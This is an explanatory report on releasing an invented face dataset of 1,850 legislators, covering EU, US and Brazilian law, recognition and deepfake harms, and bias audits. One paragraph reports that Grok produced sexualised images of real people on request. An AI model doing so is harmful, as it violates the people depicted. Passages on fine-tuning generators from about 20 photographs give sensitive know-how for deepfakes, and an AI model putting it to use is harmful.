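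The second ban covers systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by inferring their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It doesn't apply to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The AI Act therefore allows creators to attach party and ethnicity labels if they acquired the data lawfully, which depends on the GDPR. Someone who trained a model on those labels to guess strangers' politics from their faces, and then put it into service, would break the ban.

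The AI Act exempts systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. A university could probably test a classifier that infers political views from photos in the laboratory, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that downloads the same dataset to build a product.

### The position in December 2026

The EU has amended the AI Act but not yet the GDPR. The amendments are in Regulation 2026/1744, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm Abreu Advogados reports in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) that they add two prohibited practices, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard (2026), lists a ban on explicit deepfakes among the changes. The bans on scraping and categorisation remain. The duties for high-risk systems,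 including some biometric ones, won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Italian law firm Legance (2026).

The most important change for audits is a wider permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the agreed text allows this where strictly necessary, in high-risk and other systems alike. The original AI Act had a similar permission, but only for high-risk systems and only if nobody passed the data to other parties. The Commission's proposal for the new rule kept the condition against sharing. This kind of permission helps a company audit its own software, but it gives little support to researchers who want to publish ethnicity labels.

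The GDPR amendments are still proposals. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission proposed to narrow. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, after which the institutions can negotiate.

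The Council would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, and people would keep the right to object. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would make almost any use of data "in the context of AI" lawful, and that people already have the right to object. Rudl is more cautious and calls legitimate interests a shaky legal basis.

Even if noyb is right, dataset creators would still have to comply with Article 9. The Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data in AI development, and a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU suggested limiting it to incidental and residual data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes this as data that developers never wanted but can't fully avoid. An ethnicity column that the creators added on purpose would not fit that description.

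### Illinois and the Diversity in Faces lawsuits

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so what is allowed depends largely on the state. The best-known state law on faces is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a private organisation to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric identifiers, why, and for how long, and to obtain a written release. The organisation also needs consent to disclose the identifiers, and it can't sell them at all.

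The act covers scans of face geometry but expressly excludes photographs. Companies have argued that this also excludes anything computed from a photograph. Judges have mostly rejected that argument, because otherwise the act would hardly apply to face recognition. In 2024, in a case about people who weren't Facebook users, a federal appeals court held that the act doesn't cover numbers computed from a face if they can't identify the person. An embedding stored next to a name can identify the person, so this limit doesn't exclude it.

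The act has no exception for public figures, for research or for pictures that are already public. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of web images, argued that the US Constitution's free speech guarantee protected its use of public photographs. In 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and Clearview settled it the following year.

People can sue under the Illinois act without showing harm. It provides damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The total can be large. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over its photo-tagging feature. In 2024 Illinois amended the act so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method no longer increase the damages.

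IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset led to the lawsuits closest to this subject. IBM had published measurements of the faces in about a million photographs. Two Illinois residents whose pictures were included sued IBM in 2020, and that September a federal judge allowed most of their claims to proceed, without deciding whether the dataset was unlawful.

The same two people sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading the dataset. Both companies won in October 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. At Microsoft, a contractor and an intern working in other states had downloaded the files and found them unsuitable for their projects. The judge didn't decide that research datasets are exempt, so the rulings offer little reassurance to a company that did the same work in Chicago.

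Universities have more protection. The act doesn't cover state agencies. It also exempts financial institutions as defined by federal law, which can include universities that handle student loans, and courts have dismissed claims against several private universities on this ground. Student loans have little to do with face recognition research, so creators shouldn't assume that every court will accept this argument.

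Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Since January 2026, a picture on the internet hasn't counted as consent under that law unless the person made it public themselves. The law also exempts much AI training, but not systems used to identify a specific individual. A legislator's own campaign photographs would therefore be easier to use in Texas than in Illinois.

New lawsuits continue to appear. In September 2026, Kimery reported on one that accuses Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs (*Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*).

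### The right of publicity and other likeness laws

Many US states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or image. California's statute applies to anyone who knowingly uses a person's photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent, and sets minimum damages of $750. Illinois's statute sets a minimum of $1,000. Both make exceptions for news and public affairs.

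These laws are unlikely to apply to a free dataset for researchers. The risk grows if the creators sell access, or if a company uses a senator's picture from the dataset to advertise its software. The right of publicity also continues after death, for 70 years in California and 50 in Illinois, whereas the GDPR doesn't protect the dead.

Newer laws focus on imitations. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects voices as well as likenesses, and makes people liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce someone's likeness without permission. It wouldn't stop the release of an ordinary test set, but it could apply to a company that uses 50 photographs of a singer to build a generator of fake pictures of her. Dataset creators can reduce this risk by excluding image generation from the permitted uses.

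### How Brazil differs

Brazil's 2018 data protection law resembles the GDPR but is stricter about sensitive data. It treats biometric data as sensitive whenever it is linked to a person, even if the purpose is not to identify anyone. This largely rules out the European argument that training a model on images avoids the sensitive-data rules because it isn't meant to identify anyone. The law waives consent for ordinary data that people have manifestly made public, but its rules on sensitive data contain no matching waiver.

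The third difference favours researchers. Brazil's law lets research bodies process sensitive data for studies without consent, but requires them to anonymise it where possible. Under the GDPR, they would also need a further national law that allows this. Only public bodies and non-profit organisations based in Brazil qualify, so a Brazilian university could use this provision for photographs of deputies, but a foreign company couldn't. The provision covers conducting a study more clearly than giving the files to others.

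### The legislator dataset in Berlin and Chicago

Suppose a private research institute in Berlin and a company in Chicago each hold the invented dataset, which now has 86,000 photographs of 1,850 legislators. Both have written to all the legislators, and 555 of them (30%) have agreed in writing. The rest haven't replied.

| | Berlin institute | Chicago company |
|---|---|---|
| Named photographs | Personal data, so it needs a legal basis and must inform people | Outside the biometric privacy act |
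| Embeddings | Sensitive if used for identification, so an exception is needed | Written release needed from each person |
| Party labels | Sensitive, but legislators have probably made them public | Not covered by the act |
| Ethnicity labels | Sensitive, so consent or the research exception is needed | Not covered by the act |
| No reply to the letter | The person can stay if another legal basis applies | Photographs can stay, but the company can't compute embeddings |

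The Berlin institute should rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for the photographs. Because it holds sensitive data on a large scale, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. It can openly publish the pictures and labels of the 555 people who consented, about 25,800 photographs, if their consent explicitly covered open publication. For the other 1,295, German law favours sharing with approved researchers, and the institute must leave out the ethnicity labels unless it can show that its research interests substantially outweigh the interests of the people pictured. If an approved researcher works outside the EU, the institute may need standard contract terms for the transfer.

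The Chicago company does not have this problem with ethnicity, but embeddings create a serious legal risk for it. If it used face recognition to check all 1,850 people, it would be doing so without a written release from 1,295 of them. Damages would total about $1.3 million at $1,000 each, or about $6.5 million at $5,000 each. Legislators from outside Illinois might struggle to bring a claim, but the company did the work in Illinois, a connection that was missing in the cases against Microsoft and Amazon. It could avoid most of the risk by checking the photographs by eye, which would take about 240 hours at ten seconds per picture.

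The texts of the two laws make clear that named photographs are personal data in the EU, that the Illinois act excludes photographs themselves, and that neither law treats silence as consent. It is unclear whether testing software on named people counts as identifying them under the GDPR when the tester has no interest in who they are, and whether declaring one's ethnicity on an election form makes it manifestly public. The Diversity in Faces rulings don't settle how the Illinois act applies to a free research dataset made within the state.

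## Estimating the harm to the people pictured

Most photographs of public figures in a dataset are already online, so a release decision should depend on the harm that the release adds. For example, someone who wants to make a fake picture of a prime minister can find photographs of her without a research dataset.

### What a release adds to photographs already online

A dataset gathers the photographs, attaches names to them, removes wrong matches and lets people download everything at once. Removing wrong matches matters a lot because captions on the web are unreliable. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found that the people and art styles they studied appeared in only about 60% of the web images whose captions mentioned them. In a well-checked dataset, nearly every picture shows the named person.

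The invented dataset saves more time the more legislators someone wants to find. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to find and check 46 photographs of one legislator. Someone fixated on a single member would save 15 minutes, while someone who wants all 1,850 members would save about 460 hours. The release therefore matters most for uses that target a whole parliament, such as building a gallery to pick out its members in crowd photographs.

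How much work the dataset saves a stranger also depends on how famous the pictured person is. An image search for a party leader returns hundreds of correct pictures. A search for a little-known member with a common name may return mostly pictures of other people, so the creators' checking saves the stranger much more work.

### Whether being in the training data makes a person easier to recognise

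In 2020 Dulhanty and Wong published the first test of this, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*. They used ArcFace, a leading open-source face recogniser trained on a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M with 93,431 people. They randomly picked 1,000 people from VGGFace2 whose names were among those in the training data and 1,000 whose names weren't. Each group was half men and half women, with 50 photographs per person.

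Researchers hid one photograph of a person among more than a million photographs of strangers, then searched for it with each of the person's other 49 photographs. They did this for every photograph, making 2.45 million searches each for people in the training data and people outside it. The top result was correct in 79.71% of searches for people in the training data and 75.73% for the others. Most of the gap came from women, whose rates were 80.93% and 74.17%, compared with 78.50% and 77.30% for men.

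The experiment covered only one model, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. People on Microsoft's list may have had clearer pictures, for example, and some of the test photographs themselves may have been in the training data. Dulhanty and Wong called for tests on other models and datasets.

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, retrained the software to avoid comparing different people. They found that 2,009 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild were also in another cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M. They then trained the software twice with each of six methods, once with those people in the training data and once without them, keeping the total number of identities about the same.

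Including the people in the dataset made almost no difference on ordinary photographs. Averaged over the six methods, accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points for faces with digitally added masks and by 1.0 point for images altered to fool recognisers. Wu and colleagues report gains of 0.04 to 1.01 points, but their summary mostly repeats the figures for one method. They had also merged folders when one person's photographs were split under several labels. On the three easier tests, the small gain disappeared when they left the folders split, which suggests that cleaning a dataset increases the effect of including someone in it.

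The effect looks larger at strict thresholds. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) set a recogniser to wrongly match only one in a million pairs of different people. It failed to match 1.38% of same-person pairs in a test set where nearly nine in ten people also seemed to be in its training data. When they removed those people and reset the threshold, it failed to match 19.14% of the remaining same-person pairs.

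Much of that rise came from resetting the threshold, which doesn't happen when a system in use processes a new face. With the original threshold, the recogniser missed 4.72% of pairs showing people outside its training data, about 3.4 times the rate for the full test set. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. However, Dai and colleagues didn't retrain the model, so the people outside its training data may simply have had worse photographs.

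Being in the training data can also help a person. Dai and colleagues found that the highest similarity scores between strangers were much lower among people the model had trained on, so software should be less likely to mistake them for one another.

The effect of inclusion probably also depends on how many other people are in the training data. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 recognisers and measured how tightly each person's embeddings clustered. The clustering revealed some information about whose images were in the training data, but less as they added more people. A legislator would therefore stand out less in a model trained on hundreds of thousands of people than in one trained on this dataset alone.

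For most legislators, being in a gallery matters more than being in the training data. In the 2020 experiment, ArcFace still found the right photograph in three out of four searches for people who weren't in its training data, because the gallery contained one photograph of each of them.

### Image generators that know a face by name

Some image generators can produce a recognisable likeness of a person from their name alone, which researchers call identity memorisation. A developer who trains a generator on images labelled with people's names could increase the number of people it can depict this way.

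Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, measured it for 1,269 public figures with English Wikipedia pages, from global stars to people whose pages hardly anyone visits. They asked four generators for "a picture of the person", followed by the name, and made four images per name with each. They then compared the generated faces with a real photograph using a score called reference similarity:

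*s* = (*e*₁ · *g* + *e*₂ · *g* + … + *e*ₖ · *g*) / *k*

Here *g* is the embedding of the real photograph, and *e*₁ to *e*ₖ are the embeddings of the *k* generated faces, in this case four. Every embedding has length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity, and *s* is the average of these similarities. If four generated faces of a senator score 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 against her real photograph, *s* is 0.4. For the actress Casey Wilson, two versions of the generator SDXL scored above 0.37, while two versions of its competitor Flux scored below 0.07.

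More famous people tended to have higher reference similarity scores. The correlation between these scores and fame, measured by the logarithm of Wikipedia page views, ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the four generators, so fame accounts for roughly 13% to 28% of the variation.

Alper and colleagues also looked for memorisation without using real photographs. For each real name they invented a similar one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a generator has memorised a face, its images of that person resemble one another and differ from its images for other names. They scored how well these two signs separated real names from invented ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the more famous half of the real names, the score was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the generator. For the least famous tenth, it was between 0.41 and 0.56, so the generators apparently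 drew generic faces for most of these people.

This is only partly reassuring for obscure legislators. The less famous half as a whole scored between 0.64 and 0.76, so some people of modest fame seem to be recognisable. The score is also an imperfect measure of likeness. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.56 overall and only 0.47 for women. All four generators are at least two years old, and newer ones may produce recognisable images of more people.

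### How many photographs a generator needs

Verma and colleagues estimated the "imitation threshold", the number of images of a person a generator must be trained on before it can imitate them. They compared different people within existing models because the direct method, training many models with different numbers of photographs of the same person, would cost far too much.

They estimated how often each of 400 politicians and 400 celebrities appeared in LAION, the collection of web images used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then generated 1,000 images of each person and measured how closely these resembled the training images. Finally, they sorted the people by number of training images and used a statistical method to find where the resemblance first jumped.

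In two versions of Stable Diffusion, the jump came at 234 images for politicians and 364 for celebrities. In a later version, it came at 369 and 527. Verma and colleagues suggest that the models need fewer images of politicians because more of those images show them alone. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many single-person pictures as celebrities. One woman with 706 images appeared alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her badly.

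The method assumes that people are interchangeable, that nothing else explains the jump and that every photograph has the same effect on the model. The finding about single-person pictures casts doubt on the last assumption. Variant spellings of names can also make the image counts wrong. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 training images, yet the model imitated her well. Another 12,177 images used the spelling "Thandie".

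The legislator dataset has about 46 photographs per person, well below these thresholds. But a developer would normally add it to a much larger collection. A legislator with 200 images already there would reach 246, enough to pass the lower threshold for politicians, provided the new photographs weren't duplicates. A model may also learn more from tightly cropped pictures of one face than from typical web images.

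The thresholds don't apply to fine-tuning, in which someone adapts an existing generator using a small set of extra photographs. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that 20 clear photographs of a person can be enough. It also found that people now make sexual images and videos from a single photograph. Limiting the dataset to fewer than 234 images of each legislator therefore wouldn't protect them from someone who wants to make fakes of them.

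### Who is targeted in sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images or videos of real people, usually made without their consent. They are the best-documented serious abuse of photographs like those in the dataset. Early targets were mostly famous women. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which female entertainers made up 99% of the targets on deepfake pornography sites. On YouTube, 81% of the targets were female entertainers and 12% were female politicians.

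The tools have since become much easier to obtain. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found almost 35,000 deepfake models that had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of more than 2,000 that they examined in detail, 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of a site where users offer rewards for generated content, found about nine female deepfake targets for every male one. It suggests that public figures are more exposed because so many pictures of them are online.

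Private people are now targets too. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual fakes from a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. They classified 55.8% as showing people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of this difference comes from the choice of site, since a major site in earlier studies allowed only celebrity targets. The classifier was also only 88% accurate on a test of 100 images. Even so, the board shows that many people want fakes of someone they know.

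Among celebrities, the abuse was concentrated on a few people. Cui and colleagues identified 2,700 celebrities, a category that included politicians and influencers with over 10,000 followers. The 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of the celebrity material.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied public requests to Grok, the AI system built into the social network X. It confirmed that around 3% of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok produced an image contained sexualised images of real people made on request. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Celebrities made up 23.9% of targets, private individuals 22.7% and politicians 5.3% (97 entries). These shares are rough because the software that assigned the roles was right only 52% of the time in a check. Politicians are clearly among the targets, but the figures don't show how likely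 an ordinary legislator is to become one.

No published study appears to have traced sexual deepfakes to a research face dataset. People requesting fakes on 4chan usually posted a photograph of the person, and on X the pictures came from posts on the platform, so there was little need for a dataset. Still, the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that datasets are harmless, because the same photographs are usually on the web and it is rarely possible to tell from a finished fake where its maker found them.

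A dataset would be most useful to someone who wants to make fakes of many people. Cui and colleagues found 864 models fine-tuned to produce sexual content of particular people, and nearly all the celebrities they could identify as targets were women. The legislator dataset has about 46 checked photographs per member, more than twice the 20 that can be enough for fine-tuning. With a script, someone could use it to fine-tune a separate model for every woman in parliament.

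Creators also may not be able to count on the law to prevent this. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums around the time the United States made sharing such images a federal crime and a leading deepfake site closed. They suggest that these events may have changed where and when people made and shared fakes without reducing the total.

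### An estimate for the legislator dataset

A simple estimate of the added deepfake risk is the product of three numbers: the number of people in a group, the share of them who would become targets in a year without the release, and the proportion by which the release would raise that share. Suppose 150 of the 1,850 legislators are well known, such as ministers and party leaders, and the other 1,700 are not. The percentages below are invented, because nobody has measured them.

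| | Well-known members | Less-known members |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 150 | 1,700 |
| Yearly risk without the release | 40% | 1% |
| Targets per year without the release | 60 | 17 |
| Proportional increase due to the release | 1% | 10% |
| Extra targets per year | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Well-known members suffer most of the abuse, but less-known members bear nearly three-quarters of the harm added by the release. This is because the dataset gives an abuser almost nothing new about a minister, but saves the abuser more work when the target is an obscure member.

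This result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is the hardest to justify. If the release raised the less-known members' risk by only 1%, it would add about one target in that group every six years. If it raised their risk by 50%, because someone used the dataset to make fakes of the whole parliament, it would add 8.5 targets a year. The less-known members bear most of the added harm if their risk rises by more than about 3.5%.

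The same approach works for unwanted identification. Suppose that, in a year, 40 less-known members appear in photographs of sensitive events, such as addiction support meetings, and that someone tries to identify them by matching the photographs against the dataset. Without the dataset, viewers might recognise four of them. With it, software might identify 30, or 26 more, if it does as well as ArcFace did with people outside its training data. Also training the software on the dataset might add four percentage points, or one or two more people.

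The figure of 30 could be too high, because event photographs are often blurred or taken from the side. The increase would also be much smaller for anyone who can already use a search engine like Clearview AI's. And the software could misidentify strangers as legislators, so a member might have to deny attending an event she never went to.

Identification looks like the more common added harm for less-known members, and sexual deepfakes look like the more severe one. A combined count would hide this difference, so creators should report the two separately.

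Creators can replace some of the invented numbers by asking every legislator, since they are already writing to them all, whether anyone has made sexual fakes of them or used a photograph to stalk them. The answers would give a rough baseline for each group, although members who have suffered abuse may be more or less willing to reply. Creators should also offer to leave out anyone with a particular safety concern, such as a stalker, whatever the averages are, because an average may not describe that person's risk.

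## Estimating the risk of discrimination

A face dataset can also harm people who aren't in it, because developers use it to build and test software that is then used on other people. This software can lead to discrimination in three ways. It can make more errors on some groups than on others. It can guess someone's ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or another legally protected trait from their face. It can also help someone single out members of a group by recognising them correctly. More accurate software reduces unequal errors but makes singling people out easier, so creators should estimate these risks separately.

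### Unequal errors in gender classifiers

The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose parliaments with a high share of women, in countries near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. They labelled skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, rather than race, because skin colour varies widely within racial categories and the categories differ between countries.

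In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. For lighter-skinned men it was at most 0.8%. Earlier test sets had made such gaps hard to see because they included few darker-skinned people. In two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so poor results for the rest had little effect on the average.

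The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis for South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no errors on anyone else. The training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender, so skin colour may not be the direct cause.

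The audit is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested products from 2017 on a task that isn't face recognition, but it changed how researchers run audits. In *Gender shades*, her thesis on the same project, Buolamwini (2017) recommended reporting accuracy separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. CelebSET, an audit dataset of 80 celebrities, uses the same four groups.

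Raji and colleagues used it in October 2019 to test systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a smaller American company. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |

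Earlier public audits had covered Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers but not Clarifai's. Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed their gender gaps, but their age gaps were close to 30 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what auditors measure. Gaps in age estimation have since narrowed in the newest software submitted to NIST, the US standards agency, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

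CelebSET is too small to measure modest gaps. With 20 people per group, one celebrity whom the software never recognises lowers the group's accuracy by five points. Microsoft's 3.9-point gap in naming is smaller than that, while Clarifai's gender gap is equivalent to nearly four people. The groups also differ in age. The lighter-skinned women average 32 and the darker-skinned men 41, so age could partly explain an apparent effect of skin colour or gender.

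### Face recognition of Brazilian politicians

UFPR-PEs, the Brazilian benchmark from August 2026, tests face recognition itself. Diano and colleagues cut 10,811 public videos of 5,103 politicians to 30 seconds each and extracted 547,519 frames. The self-declared race labels are white, black, yellow, indigenous and *parda*. In the 2022 census, 45.3% of Brazilians chose *parda*, a category based on appearance and social perception. Benchmarks designed around American or European categories have no equivalent of *parda*.

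The table shows how the software did on the easy, medium and hard frames, which the researchers defined by similarity to the official portrait.

| Frames | Similarity to portrait | Share of frames | Right person ranked first | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 or more | 44% | 99.97% | Nearly perfect for all |
| Medium | Between 0.30 and 0.60 | 51% | 98.97% | Very high for all |
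| Hard | 0.30 or less | 5% | 19.10% | White highest, then black and *parda*, then yellow and indigenous |

The hard frames produce about 88% of all errors, so any difference between groups depends mostly on them. Diano and colleagues chart the group results but describe only their order in the text. The order also depends on the task. When the person in a frame might not be in the gallery, indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy and yellow politicians the lowest. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the software is generally worse at recognising indigenous faces.

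The definition of "hard" is a bigger problem. It is based on similarity to the portrait, which also affects the software's accuracy, so the hard set includes the software's failures along with pictures that are blurred or taken from the side. In the verification test, the hard frames scored 0.44 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. Bad pictures alone should lower the score only to about 0.5, which suggests that the sorting lowered it further.

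Sorting frames by difficulty can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose two groups have 1,000 frames each, and the software rates 30 frames of group A and 90 of group B as hard. In both groups, it identifies 20% of the hard frames and all the others. The groups look equal within each difficulty level, but the software misses 24 frames of group A and 72 of group B, three times as many.

A fairer method would define difficulty by something the recogniser doesn't affect, such as resolution, blur or the angle of the head. The researchers could also publish each group's overall accuracy and the share of its frames in the hard set. Annotators checked every frame by eye and removed wrongly matched faces, but this doesn't change how the benchmark sorts the correct ones. The benchmark also covers only one recognition model.

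### Current official tests

Recent British tests give clearer figures for each group. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports on the software that police use to search custody photographs. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month over some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). To test the software, the laboratory searched about 180,000 custody photographs for 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, who had all given informed consent and whose photographs it used for the searches.

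When the person was in the collection, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, with almost no difference between groups. The gaps appeared in searches for people who weren't in the collection, where the software should return nobody. They depended heavily on the threshold for reporting a match.

| Group | Wrong match at 0.80 | Wrong match at 0.85 | Wrong match at 0.90 | Right person found at 0.90 |
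|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who aren't in the collection would produce a wrong match, compared with fewer than one for white people. Most wrong matches share the ethnicity and gender of the person in the search photograph, so the risk falls mainly on Black women whose custody photographs the police hold. At 0.90 the wrong matches disappeared, but the software missed more Black people than white people who were in the collection.

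The two kinds of error may have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. The rate of wrong matches varies between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. A dataset of one country's legislators could add to this problem if developers trained on it alone.

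By March 2026, face recognition errors had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. When the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, false alarms were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

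Newer software does better. The British police were using an old version when the laboratory tested it, and the vendor says later versions have much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The planned replacement, made by Idemia, found every person it should have and made no wrong matches in any group at certain thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a separate test of software for live video, found no statistically significant differences at two of three thresholds.

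A difference can be real without being statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the custody software made wrong matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none of the searches for white people. The laboratory considered the differences between groups too small to test for significance at this threshold, and only 60 of the 401 people in its test were Black women.

Good test results also don't guarantee fair use. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces lobbied successfully to reverse a measure against bias because it gave them fewer potential suspects. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) whether police were still using the old software and whether they had to use the new software at its unbiased settings.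 Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that police inspectors found in November that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead and needs other evidence.

### Guessing sexual orientation and political views

Some researchers have tried to predict protected traits from faces. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, released the most disputed of these studies, which used photographs from a dating website. They computed embeddings with a face recogniser that Oxford researchers had trained on images of celebrities, then fitted a simple statistical model to distinguish gay from straight people. A dataset of public figures thus helped them infer a trait that the dataset's creators had never labelled.

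Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model picked the gay man 81% of the time. Its accuracy for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges who saw one photograph of each person were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

In 2021 Kosinski published a similar study of political views, using more than a million profile photographs from Facebook and a dating website. Given photographs of a liberal and a conservative, the model correctly picked the liberal 72% of the time. When the two people had the same age, gender and ethnicity, it was right 69% of the time, so most of its success didn't depend on those traits.

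Critics object that such models rely on grooming and photographic style instead of the face itself. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance. They used the answers to guess which woman was straight in pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman. Choosing the one who wore eyeshadow, or choosing at random if both or neither did, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions about appearance raised this to 70%, almost the same as the model's 71%. The three researchers also suggested that gay and straight men tend to photograph themselves from different angles.

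In 2019 John Leuner repeated the work on 20,910 other dating photographs and reached 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. The models' predictions didn't change when he altered make-up, glasses, facial hair or the angle of the head. However, a model given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63% and 72%. Colours and brightness therefore carried much of the information, which supports the critics.

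The other reply comes from the 2023 study that used profile images of 3,401 legislators. Its researchers first photographed 591 people in a laboratory without make-up, jewellery or facial hair, with their hair tied back and their expressions neutral. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with political views after the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity. The same model's predictions for the legislators' images had a correlation of about 0.13. If the two political sides were equally large and their scores followed bell curves, the model would correctly tell which member of a left–right pair was which about 57% of the time.

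The laboratory study suggests that a small part of the signal remains when grooming and photographic style are removed, at least for political views. Most of the accuracy on ordinary photographs probably comes from how people present themselves, so a model may not work as well elsewhere. One trained on legislators' portraits might learn which photographers each party hires and then fail on strangers' holiday pictures. The source of the signal matters less to the people affected, because an employer who rejects someone for seeming gay discriminates whether the software relied on the person's jaw shape or haircut.

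### Why most people flagged don't have the trait

These accuracy figures come from pairs in which exactly one person has the trait. Someone screening a population doesn't have such pairs, and a rare trait then produces many false alarms. Suppose 5% of people have a trait. A classifier flags 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 people:

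- 500 have the trait, and the classifier flags 400 of them.
- 9,500 don't have it, and the classifier flags 1,900 of them.

It flags 2,300 people in total and is wrong about 1,900 of them, or 83%. The general formula for the share of flagged people who don't have the trait is

(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of people with the trait, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. Here it gives 0.19 / 0.23, or about 0.83. If half the population had the trait, the same classifier would be wrong about only 20% of those it flagged.

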